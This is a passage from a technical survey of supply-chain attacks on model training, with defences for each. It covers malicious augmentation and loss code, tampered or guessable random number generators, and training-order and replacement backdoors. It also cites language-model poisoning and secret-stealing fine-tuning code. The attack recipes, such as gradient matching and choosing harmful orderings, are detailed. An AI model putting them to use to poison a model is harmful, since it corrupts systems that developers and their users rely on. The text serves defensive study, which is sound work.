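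**Checking the dataset.** The developer can check pictures already collected by shrinking each one twice, once normally and once after applying the median filter, and comparing the two versions patch by patch. In the 2023 study, this caught about 53% of the small black squares and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean pictures. A reviewer should then take the pictures whose two versions differ most and view them at the size the model receives, next to the originals and their labels.

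## Vetting the code that transforms the data

Choosing a safe scaling algorithm helps only if the installed library runs it. Training pipelines load a lot of third-party code, which can poison data in memory while the stored dataset stays clean. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, sort backdoor attacks into six groups by point of entry. They judge that poisoned code requires the least access, because the attacker doesn't need to see the data or the model. It could also reach the most victims, because many developers use the same frameworks.

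### Three malicious augmentation functions

Rance and colleagues wrote three augmentation functions that plant backdoors. The simplest is only a few lines long and works like the malicious library in the road-sign example, which rotated some photographs and changed their labels. Ordinary transformations other than rotation can also serve as the trigger.

Anyone who compares the augmented images with their labels can spot this, unless the function imitates CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. An altered label then isn't suspicious. With CutMix as the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

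The second function does not change the labels. It uses a generative model, a neural network that some developers use to produce extra training images. When the malicious version received a handwritten 1, it sometimes returned a 0 with a trigger pattern. The pipeline kept the label "1", as it would for any altered copy, so the model being trained learned to read a 0 with the pattern as a 1. Reading the code would not expose this attack, because the malicious behaviour is in the generative model's weights.

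The third function imitates AugMix, a published method that puts an image through several chains of simple transformations and blends the results with the original. Honest code draws the blending weights at random, but the malicious function calculates them:

1. It makes a poisoned copy of the batch, with a visible trigger and false labels, and computes the gradient $g_{\text{poison}}$ that this copy produces in a surrogate model.
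2. It blends the clean images using random weights $w$, keeps the true labels, and computes the gradient $g_{\text{blend}}(w)$.
3. It adjusts the weights 200 times to bring the two gradients closer together: $\min_w \lVert g_{\text{poison}} - g_{\text{blend}}(w)\rVert$.
4. It discards the poisoned copy and passes the blended images to the training code.

In SGD, the data affect the model only through the gradient, so if the two gradients match, the blended images change the model just as the poisoned copy would.

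The table shows the results. The clean accuracy is for images without the trigger.

| Malicious function | Dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| Generative model | MNIST | 99.7% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 83.8% | 79.1% |

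An ordinary accuracy test would catch the generative attack but miss the rotation attack. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the generative attack lowered clean accuracy by at least 31 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from poor image quality rather than the backdoor. The MNIST baseline is the same as for a model trained without augmentation, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

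The AugMix attack took ten malicious batches of 128 images, after ten normal epochs. The success rate was lower with smaller batches, at 84.7% for batches of 32. The surrogate had the same design as the victim's model, but in practice an attacker might have to guess that design.

A reviewer who looked through those ten batches would find nothing wrong with any single image, because every label is correct and unmodified AugMix code could have produced each image. The attack lies in how the blending weights combine across a batch, which shows up only in the gradient. Other clues are a drop of nearly five points in clean accuracy, noticeably slower augmentation, and source code that contains a second model and an optimisation loop, neither of which AugMix needs.

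### A loss function that makes its own poison

Checks on images and labels usually end when a batch reaches the code that computes the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put their attack there. Their code receives a clean batch, copies it, adds the trigger and false labels to the copies, and runs the model on both versions. It then returns a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

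The code recalculates the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ during training so that neither task crowds out the other. The training code then uses the resulting loss to update the model, as it would any other loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the backdoor worked 99% of the time and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. One version used a single pixel as the trigger. The poisoned copies exist only in memory, so even a complete record of the batches the data loader delivered would not include them.

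Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in popular libraries checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, not that its value was correct. They proposed and prototyped a stricter check based on the computational graph, the record of the operations that lead from the inputs to the loss. Running the model a second time adds a branch to this graph, which a defender can detect by comparing the graph with a trusted copy. The check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and cannot tamper with the trusted copy.

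The same approach works on language models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the code that comes with a downloaded model. While a company fine-tunes the model on its own machines, the code searches the training data for secrets, such as passwords, and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger.

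### Seeds and random number generators

Shuffling and augmentation both need random numbers, which software usually calculates with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator starts from a seed and applies a fixed formula repeatedly. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. The sequence looks irregular, but anyone who knows the formula and the seed can reproduce it. PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, uses the same type of formula with 128-bit numbers and then scrambles the result.

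In the road-sign pipeline, the random number generator determines which photographs share a batch, which ones the software rotates and by how much, and the model's starting parameters. Someone who knows the seed can predict all of this, while controlling the generator also lets them choose it. They can damage a model just by choosing the order of its training data.

Some developers also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the gradients so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's data. This protection fails if an attacker can recalculate the noise and subtract it.

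Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, audited the generators in thirteen machine-learning packages. Many packages take their default seed from the operating system, which collects unpredictable physical events such as keyboard timings. There are exceptions:

- PyTorch, a leading framework, uses the system clock on 32-bit Windows.
- Keras uses a fixed piece of text, "global_seed".
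- TensorFlow Privacy uses the clock for one of its kinds of privacy noise.
- JAX makes users supply the seed, which helps them reproduce results but leaves security up to them.

The noise added for differential privacy must come from a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can feasibly distinguish from true randomness. Only two of the packages, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered secure randomness for this noise. Opacus turns it off by default because it is slow, and the add-on it relies on has not had an update since 2021.

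A seed taken from the clock can be easy to guess. TensorFlow Federated, which lets many devices train one model without pooling their data, seeds its noise generator with the server's start time. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that a participant who knows this time to within ten seconds has about ten million seeds to try, one for each microsecond. An ordinary computer can search that many. The participant could then remove the noise and try to reconstruct other people's training data.

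### Tampering that randomness tests miss

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered PCG64 itself to attack randomised smoothing, which measures how far an input can change before a model's answer does. The method adds noise to the input thousands of times and calculates a safe margin from the model's answers, assuming that the noise is normally distributed. NumPy makes each noise value from a 64-bit random number, one bit of which sets the value's sign.

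In the most extreme attack, the altered generator made every negative value positive. This overstated the safe margin by a factor of up to 81, but the model then correctly classified only 287 of the 374 pictures it had got right with unaltered noise. A subtler version flipped every fifth negative value. The model still classified 363 of the 374 correctly, yet the margin was overstated by a factor of up to 18, and by a factor of more than two for 5% of the pictures compared. The attack affects the safety assessment of a finished model, not its training, but NumPy's generator also supplies random numbers for shuffling and augmentation.

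One of NIST's 15 statistical tests for random number generators counts ones and zeros. It can catch the subtler attack, but only with far more than the 100 bits NIST recommends as a minimum for this test. The attack makes one bit in every 64 a one 40% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the overall share of ones by only 0.16 percentage points. Dahiya and colleagues found that pass rates dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits. With a million bits, 299 of 1,000 sequences passed, while at least 980 should pass with a good generator.

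The tampering is easier to catch in the finished noise, where about 600 of 1,000 values would be positive instead of the expected 500. But no single test suits every attack. Another version of the attack, which moved some values closer to the mean, passed a standard normality test on 5,000 values. Dahiya and colleagues recommend using several tests, each on about 100,000 values.

Even a long series of tests can't show whether somebody knows a generator's seed, because a good generator's output has no patterns the tests can detect, whether the seed is secret or public. Prabhu and colleagues are right that NumPy's generators are not cryptographically secure. Dahiya and colleagues describe one of them, PCG64, as secure partly because it passes the NIST tests, but passing those tests is necessary for security, not sufficient.

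An attacker can also exploit a random number generator that works correctly. For example, an insider could try 1,000 seeds, look at the shuffle each one produces, and use the one that does the most harm. Tests of the generator's output would not detect this.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to hide a backdoor in a simple type of model whose training code draws random features and then fits a classifier to them. The attacker changes only the distribution of the random features. Without a secret key, nobody can feasibly tell the altered features from unaltered ones, even with full access to the model's weights. With the key, the attacker can make small changes to an input that flip the model's answer. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random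 Fourier Features* (2026) turned the construction into working code. Few developers use such models today, but the result shows that no practical test of random-looking numbers can catch every kind of tampering.

### Checking the code and its output

**Pinning and signing dependencies** comes first because it takes little effort and happens before training. The developer fixes the exact version of each library, records its hash so that the installer rejects altered files, and verifies the supplier's digital signature. The developer should also record the hash of any generative model used to augment the data.

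Hashing only the trained model doesn't detect changes to the code that runs with it. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced an image generator's random number function and forced the generator to produce pictures the attacker had chosen, without changing the model file. That attack happens after training, but a malicious package could replace the same function during training. The altered package would have a different hash from the genuine one.

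Pinning does not help if the supplier signed a malicious version. Prabhu and colleagues note that signing tools such as Sigstore and in-toto do not protect against insecure code that a supplier wrote by mistake. Someone still has to review the code, and a review could expose the rotation and AugMix attacks but not the generative one. None of these studies measured how often pinning or code review stops an attack.

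**Comparing a step with an independent implementation** can catch malicious code that has a valid signature. The auditor runs the same images through both versions with the same random settings and compares the output images and labels. Legitimate implementations also differ slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. For AugMix, the auditor must supply the blending weights or generate them from a known seed. If the auditor copies the weights the suspect library reports, the outputs will match and the attack will go unnoticed.

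The auditor can check the loss in the same way by recomputing its value and gradient with a few lines of plain code. These comparisons should continue throughout training because malicious code can start its attack late, as in the AugMix attack by Rance and colleagues, which began only after ten clean epochs. A generative model is harder to check because a second one, trained separately, would produce different images even if neither had been tampered with. Rance and colleagues recommend checking both the source and the output of augmentation libraries, but none of these studies tested how well a second implementation works as a defence.

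**Saving samples of what reaches the model** shows what the code did in the actual run. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) notes that saving all augmented data means storing a new copy of the dataset every epoch, so most developers could save only a sample. A sample is enough to catch frequent, visible tampering. If a function mislabels 5% of the images, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one mislabeled image. The AugMix attack would be harder to catch because it used only ten of roughly 3,900 batches, and its images would look normal even if the sample included them.

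Samples taken from the data loader miss the copies that a malicious loss function makes later, but recording the inputs every time the model runs would capture them. The road-sign model should process 30 batches per epoch, so 60 batches, or 30 of twice the normal size, would suggest tampering. This method resembles the computational-graph check but is simpler. It has a similar weakness, because malicious code in the same program might switch off the recording. None of these studies evaluated sampling as a defence.

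**Controlling the random generator** means the developer supplies the random numbers instead of the library. Each step should have its own generator, seeded from the operating system. The developer can commit to the shuffle seed in advance, keep it secret during training, and reveal it to an auditor afterwards. The seed for privacy noise must stay secret, because anyone who has it can remove the noise.

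Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that scans a library's source code for functions that use random numbers, and tested it with PyTorch. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces insecure functions with safely seeded ones and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. A second mode also runs statistical tests on the random numbers during training.

They measured the slowdown by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for one epoch. Without privacy noise, replacing the functions increased the time from 15 to 22 seconds, and the testing mode took 132 seconds. With privacy noise, replacement added 16.5% to the time, while testing initially increased it from 55 to 571 seconds. Running the tests alongside training cut this to 374 seconds, and checking only every tenth sequence cut it to 108. Many developers could accept the slowdown from replacing functions, but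 continuous testing slows training considerably even in its fastest form.

The evidence that RNGGuard stops attacks is weaker. In one trial, the researchers changed a function so that it drew a model's initial weights from the wrong distribution, and RNGGuard detected the change and restored the right one. They did not report a trial against the subtle alterations that Dahiya and colleagues made. The statistical tests use samples of only 100 numbers. Flipping every fifth negative value in such a sample would produce about 60 positive numbers instead of 50, but chance alone produces a split at least that uneven in about one sample in 18. The tests raise a warning at p-values below 0.01, so roughly one untampered sample in 100 causes a false alarm.

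Existing privacy audits do not fill this gap. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, on Opacus with secure and insecure random number generators. It reported about the same number of violations for both.

A library can also simply not use the random number generator it is given. The malicious AugMix function doesn't rely on tampered random numbers because it calculates its own blending weights, and a malicious loss function can add its trigger without any randomness. RNGGuard works by replacing functions in memory, and a malicious library that loads later could in principle replace them again in the same way.

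## Ordering the training data: attacks that change no example

A data loader can ruin a model by delivering genuine, correctly labelled photographs in a harmful order. SGD updates the model after every batch, so the effect of each batch depends on the batches before it. An attacker who controls the order can therefore slow training, stop it or, less reliably, plant a backdoor.

### Why order matters

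Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two training examples, A and B. The loss on A is $(\theta-0)^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on B is $(\theta-10)^2/2$, which is lowest at 10. The gradients are θ and θ − 10. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

- If A comes first, its gradient is 0 and θ stays where it is. B's gradient is then −10, which moves θ to 1.0.
- If B comes first, θ moves to 1.0 straight away. A's gradient is now 1.0, which pulls θ back to 0.9.

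Both runs use the same two examples once each, but they end in different places because the second gradient depends on where the first update left θ. For any two batches, with A before B, the result is approximately

$$\theta - \eta\,(\nabla L_A + \nabla L_B) + \eta^2 H_B \nabla L_A$$

where every term uses the starting value of θ. $H_B$ is the Hessian of B's loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term alone but turns the last one into $\eta^2 H_A \nabla L_B$. In the example both Hessians equal 1, so the last term is 0 when A comes first and 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 when B does, which is exactly the difference between the two runs.

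For an epoch of $N$ batches, Shumailov and colleagues give the order-dependent term as

$$\eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} H_j \nabla L_k$$

The sum pairs each batch with every earlier batch. The factor $\eta^2$ makes each pair's contribution small, but even the road-sign model's 30 batches form 435 pairs.

Random shuffling keeps these contributions from building up. If the training code in the example always uses A before B, θ eventually ends every epoch at 5.26, although the average loss is lowest at 5. If B always comes first, θ ends at 4.74. If the order is random each epoch, θ keeps fluctuating, but its long-run average is exactly 5. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) compares this to a random walk. The total of effects that point the same way grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total of effects in random directions grows only with its square root. After 10,000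 one-unit steps, the first total is 10,000 units and the second is 100.

Long runs of similar data do more harm. With 15 copies of A followed by 15 copies of B in every epoch, θ swings between 1.7 and 8.3 and ends each epoch at 8.3. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a loader delivers all the stop signs first and all the speed-limit signs last.

### How the attacker chooses an order

Calculating the Hessian term for different orders would take far too long on a real model, so the attacker in the 2021 study ranks the data by loss. A large loss usually comes with a large gradient, though Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model. The black-box attacker can't see the victim's losses and therefore uses a surrogate:

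1. During the first epoch, the attacker passes on every batch unchanged, keeps a copy and trains a surrogate model on it.
2. At the start of each later epoch, the attacker calculates the surrogate's loss on all the saved data and sorts the data by loss.
3. The attacker arranges the sorted data in a harmful sequence.
4. Whenever the training code asks for a batch, the attacker discards the honest one and delivers the next batch in the sequence. The surrogate trains on the same batch, so its losses stay close enough to the victim's to be useful.

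The researchers tried four sequences. One runs from low loss to high, and another from high to low. "Oscillating inward" starts with the highest loss, then takes the lowest, the second highest, the second lowest and so on, ending in the middle. "Oscillating outward" starts in the middle and alternates between higher and lower losses until it reaches the extremes.

The surrogate can be much weaker than the victim model. One attack on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, used LeNet-5, a tiny network from the 1990s, as its surrogate. It worked about as well as an attack with direct access to ResNet-18's losses.

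The attacker can interfere with the batches in three ways. With the 960 road-sign photographs:

- **Reordering** keeps the 30 batches as they are and changes their sequence.
- **Regrouping** ranks the photographs individually and divides them into 30 new batches, so that one batch may contain the 32 easiest photographs and another the 32 hardest. The paper calls this "reshuffling", which is easy to confuse with honest shuffling.
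- **Replacement** repeats some photographs and leaves out others.

With reordering or regrouping, the model still sees every photograph once per epoch.

### Measured damage

Shumailov and colleagues tested reordering and regrouping on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AGNews, a set of news articles that a model sorts by topic. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for batches of 32, with the range across the four sequences. Each result comes from one run, at the epoch with the lowest test loss. "Saved batches" means that the attacker kept using the data collected in the first epoch, and "fresh batches" means that the attacker used newly sampled data every epoch.

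| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, saved batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, fresh batches | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Regrouping, saved batches | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Regrouping, fresh batches | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

On CIFAR-10, regrouping did more damage than the 26% to 31% accuracy suggests, because the models reached that accuracy in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data. Once the attack began, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing with ten classes, and stayed there for almost all the remaining epochs.

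Reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 11 or 12 percentage points with saved batches, but by at most 1.1 points with fresh ones. Fresh sampling changed the contents of the batches and also made the software draw new random crops and rotations. A model trained on identical crops in every epoch can memorise them more easily, so part of the drop with saved batches may come from the lack of variety rather than the harmful order. A run with saved batches in random order would have separated the two causes, but the researchers do not report one. Either way, reordering alone is a weak attack on a pipeline that forms and augments its batches anew every epoch.

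Regrouping remained effective with fresh data, though less so on CIFAR-100. On AGNews, reordering had almost no effect. When the attacker used saved data, regrouping cut accuracy to between 57% and 66% with three of the sequences, but the oscillating inward sequence lowered it by less than two points. The text results are noisy, with a standard deviation of up to 15 points between runs, compared with 1 to 3 points for images.

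Why does regrouping do so much more harm than reordering? For a model with one parameter, the researchers worked out when sorting batches from high gradient to low is certain to increase the order-dependent term on average. If the gradients of the batches are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the curvature of the loss lies between $m$ and $M$, the condition for a long epoch is

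$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

The condition is easier to satisfy when the batches differ more. Averaging over a random batch of 32 cancels most of the differences between examples, so the spread between batches is only 18% as large as the spread between individual examples ($1/\sqrt{32}$). Grouping similar examples into the same batch keeps σ large without changing μ. The condition concerns the size of one term in the update and does not predict how much accuracy the model will lose.

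The same pattern appears in a much simpler model, a straight line fitted to points scattered around $y = 2x + 17$. When the researchers sorted the points by error and used one point per batch, the line's two parameters oscillated around the right values and never settled. With four points per batch, reordering the batches caused smaller oscillations, and the line converged.

An attacker can do lasting damage by controlling the data order for a single epoch. In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 only during the tenth of 100 epochs, then resumed honest shuffling. Filling each batch with images of a single class did the most damage and set training back for more than 90 epochs. Reordering whole batches from low loss to high still left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. An audit that samples a few epochs could easily miss such an attack. Checking five of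 the 100 epochs at random would have a 95% chance of skipping the attacked one.

### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers, including ResNet-18, have batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers rescale their inputs using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. This fitted step inside the model makes the result for each image depend on the other images in its batch. A batch of only stop signs has a different mean from a mixed batch, so these layers might account for much of the damage caused by regrouping.

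*On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* (Wu, Yun and Sra, 2023) isolated the effect of batch normalisation, but with random orders instead of malicious ones. The study trained networks either on one shuffled order repeated every epoch or on a new shuffled order each epoch. In linear networks, which lack the non-linear functions most networks use, repeating one order often made the training loss grow without limit. This did not happen without batch normalisation. Tuning the learning rate did not fix the problem, and deeper networks failed sooner. Reshuffling every epoch was much more stable. In ResNet-18, repeating one order usually just slowed training.

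They also proved why this happens in a simple case. With a repeated order, each example always shares a batch with the same other examples, so batch normalisation shifts it the same way every time. The model ends up with the best solution for this distorted dataset, which can differ from the best solution for the real one. Reshuffling every epoch changes which examples share a batch, which tends to average out the distortion.

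Neither this study nor the one by Shumailov and colleagues compared a malicious order with and without batch normalisation, so how much of the damage the layers cause is unknown. They can't account for all of it, because the straight-line model had no such layers. LeDoux also found an order that prevented learning in a model with layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately. This result matters for language models, which generally do not use batch normalisation.

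### Backdoors made from genuine examples

Shumailov and colleagues also used replacement to plant backdoors. Like the malicious AugMix function in the previous section, the attack relies on the fact that data affect the model only through the gradient. The attacker privately adds a trigger to some training images, gives them false labels and calculates the gradient they would produce. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of unaltered images from the training set and delivers the one with the most similar gradient:

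$$\min_{X_i \subset X} \left\lVert \nabla L(\hat{X}) - \nabla L(X_i) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{X}$ is the poisoned batch, which the victim never sees, and $X$ is the genuine training set. For example, in a model with one parameter, a poisoned image with a gradient of −3 has the same effect as a batch of two genuine images with gradients of −1 and −5, because SGD averages the gradients in a batch. The attacker also fills up to 30% of each malicious batch with ordinary data so the model keeps learning its normal task.

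If the chance that a random batch is close enough is $q$, the attacker has to draw

$$n = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-q)}$$

batches to keep the risk of finding none down to $p$. With $q$ at 1%, about 300 draws reduce that risk to 5%. But real models have millions of parameters, and a batch that matches the poison in some directions may not match it in others. Some gradients are impossible to imitate. If every genuine gradient were a multiple of (1, 2), no mixture of them could produce (1, 1). The attack therefore depends on rough matches over several batches.

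The researchers tested two triggers on VGG16, another image classifier, using CIFAR-10. One was a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, and the other was nine white lines at the top. The table gives the percentage of test images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across target classes.

| Trigger and attacker | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
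|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11 ± 2 | 10 ± 1 | 10 ± 2 |
| Flag, white-box | 91 ± 13 | 77 ± 17 | 69 ± 21 |
| Flag, black-box | 56 ± 20 | 49 ± 23 | 68 ± 19 |
| White lines, white-box | 34 ± 7 | 25 ± 4 | 22 ± 4 |
| White lines, black-box | 18 ± 4 | 17 ± 5 | 16 ± 4 |
| Ordinary poisoned images | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |

The success rates in the paper's summary, 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box attacker, are the best results for the flag trigger and come from different batch sizes. The white-lines trigger worked only slightly better than no attack when the attacker relied on a surrogate model. Success also depended heavily on which class the attacker wanted, as the large standard deviations show. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

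Both triggers are large. The researchers think the attack mainly controls the model's output on pictures very unlike anything in the training data, where it would make mistakes anyway. If so, a small sticker on a stop sign would probably be a poor trigger, though they did not test one.

Making a model misclassify a single chosen image was easier. After ten clean epochs, three to five malicious batches were enough for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, while MobileNet needed about ten and VGG-16 about 50. The models lost up to 10% of their accuracy.

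### Later experiments on small models

Choosing which genuine examples a model trains on can also harm its performance on one class. Wisdom, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Mole Recruitment*, looked for "moles", training images of one class that are most similar to another class according to a model. To attack the class "car", for example, they picked the 100 truck images that were most similar to cars by this measure. They added 100 random images from each of the nine CIFAR-10 classes other than truck, so that every class was equally common, and trained the finished model further on this set.

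For the most vulnerable pair of classes, this lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the attacked class by 55 points. The average loss across all pairs was only 2.7 points, because most pairs, such as frogs and horses, are too different to confuse. Combining moles from several pairs lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 14 points. The attack worked best with a few hundred moles, since a larger set includes images that are less confusing.

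This is closer to replacement than to reordering, because the extra training set leaves out most of the data. Wisdom and colleagues note that a developer who trains on all the data at once can avoid the attack by shuffling. The attack is a greater threat to a model that learns in stages and no longer sees its earlier data. In that setting, the researchers chose the moles with CLIP, a public image model, so they needed no access to the victim model. The attacked classes lost up to 48% of their previous accuracy, or up to 21% if the model kept training on some old examples.

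Li and colleagues attacked the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A neuron "dies" when its input is negative for every training example. It then passes no gradient back and may never recover. They searched for an order that pushes neurons towards this state early in training. From a pool of 5,000 images of handwritten digits, they picked the image that made the sum of the weights in one layer as small as possible after an update. They then picked the best image to follow it, and so on.

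The researchers put 100 images chosen this way at the start of the 60,000 in MNIST and left the rest alone. After five epochs, test accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% without the attack. This is weak evidence of a small effect, because each figure comes from a single run and the drop in accuracy did not grow steadily with the number of images. Accuracy fell by 0.54 points when 20 images were ordered, but by only 0.26 when 50 were. The researchers also did not measure the number of dead neurons, so the results don't confirm the proposed cause. They report larger drops, to between 86% and 88% accuracy, but those come from adding 200 artificial images to shuffled data.

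LeDoux found a far larger effect on a task that depends on a hidden pattern. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had to learn addition modulo 9,973, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 9,973. It trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. Four runs used the same examples and starting parameters and differed only in the order of the examples.

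| Order of the examples | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same order every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Random, same order every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Random, new order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

With a new order every epoch, the model memorised the training examples but could not solve new ones. When the examples were sorted by answer, it could not even memorise them. Each batch contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers and the next batch different ones, so successive updates worked against each other.

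The two successful models represented numbers as combinations of waves, which suits arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In the first, the basic wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. The number 99 appears only in how the examples were sorted, so the model had learned something from their order that no single example contained. The same frequency emerged with all six random seeds LeDoux tried, each with a different set of training pairs, although one of those models did not solve the task within the roughly 700 epochs allowed.

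Repeating a random order worked in LeDoux's experiments, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that repetition caused instability. However, Wu and colleagues' models used batch normalisation and LeDoux's did not. The arithmetic task is also unusual, because almost any fixed order of the numbers contains some periodic pattern that helps to solve it. LeDoux expects repetition to help less on tasks without this property.

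The effect of order also depends on the amount of data. With modulus 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, the model learned the task even with fresh shuffling, and a fixed order only made it about 20% faster. Order was decisive when the examples alone provided too little information. The results for fresh shuffling and for sorting by answer both come from a single seed, but the gap between 0.30% and 99.5% is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

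LeDoux also estimated how much of the gradient depends on order, by repeating epochs from the same starting point with different shuffles. The order-dependent part made up about 85% of the total gradient over an epoch, even with fresh shuffling, so an auditor can't recognise a harmful order by the size of this part alone. Most of it is noise that cancels out over time, which means the 85% figure doesn't measure how much of what a model learns is determined by order.

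### Large language models

The best evidence on large models is about when added poison appears in training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and either spread the poisoned examples evenly through the data or put them all at the beginning or the end.

Spreading the poisoned examples throughout training worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well with 100 or more poisoned examples, but only if the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it often does in practice, late poisoned examples had little effect because the last updates were so small. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, which had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

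Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor when placed at the beginning of the training data but not at the end, even though the end is normally the better position. The researchers suspect that the clean fine-tuning made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

In pre-training, timing made less difference to whether a model could learn a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained three checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. The checkpoints came from about a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway, and just before the end. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches. A backdoor learned early still has to persist through more clean training afterwards.

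The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of each poisoned batch than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, someone who controls the loader could make a small amount of poison more effective by spreading it over more batches. The difference appeared only when batches contained a lot of poison, which an outsider is unlikely to achieve.

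None of the experiments described here reordered clean text during language-model pre-training to do harm. LeDoux cites GraB, a method that chooses helpful orders and has sped up training on both language and image tasks, so order does affect language models to some extent. LeDoux also cites a study of thousands of experiments in which training on easy examples before hard ones brought only marginal benefits. The time saved by a benign method is poor evidence of how much damage an attacker could do.

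Several features of pre-training would make the known attacks harder:

- **Few repetitions.** The black-box attacker in the study by Shumailov and colleagues spends the first epoch collecting data. A language model may see most of its text only once, so the attacker would need a copy in advance or have to read far ahead. The arithmetic models had hundreds of epochs in which to absorb a repeated order.
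- **Large batches.** Pythia's batches contain 1,024 passages of text. In a test on AGNews with 50 commas as the trigger, the white-box backdoor worked 69% of the time with batches of 32 but only 5% of the time with batches of 128.
- **Cost.** The ReLU attack tries thousands of candidates for each position and replays the sequence each time. Choosing 100 images takes about 25 million updates, which would be out of the question for a large model.

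Fine-tuning is probably more exposed, because it often uses small batches and goes through a small dataset more than once. Regularly updating a model with new data also resembles the staged training in which the mole attack worked. These are reasons to protect the order of fine-tuning data, but none of these studies measured either risk on a large language model.

### Checks on the order

The simplest check against replacement attacks is to count examples. If the training code records an identifier for every example the model receives, each identifier should appear exactly once per epoch, and even a few malicious batches would leave duplicates or gaps. The count is less useful when the loader deliberately samples with replacement, because an untampered epoch then omits about 37% of the data and repeats many of the other examples. An attacker could also try to keep the count correct by building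 the malicious batches from examples not yet used in that epoch and delivering the rest later, but this would leave fewer batches to choose from.

Regrouping passes this count but changes what each batch contains. If the road-sign photographs are evenly divided among three labels, the chance that a random batch of 32 contains only one label is less than one in 100 trillion. Batches sorted by loss may contain a normal mix of labels, so an auditor should also calculate the loss of every example with one saved version of the model and compare the batch averages. In random batches of 32, the average loss varies about a sixth as much as the loss of individual examples, while in regrouped batches it varies far more than that.

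Reordering leaves the contents of each batch normal, so the auditor has to look at the sequence. A steady rise or fall in loss, or a regular alternation between high and low, would be suspicious. The auditor can also compare two epochs to find a repeated order, since two independent shuffles of 960 photographs put only one photograph in the same position on average. These checks follow from how the attacks work, but the studies did not test them as defences. An attacker who knew about them could choose a less obvious sequence.

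The developer can also limit what a compromised disk or storage system can do. Trusted training code can choose the order itself, request each file by its identifier and check the file's hash on arrival. A substituted photograph would then fail the check. Some loaders instead read files in their stored order and shuffle only a small buffer, which gives much less protection. If the files are sorted by label, with 10,000 photographs per label and a buffer of 1,000, most batches will still contain a single label.

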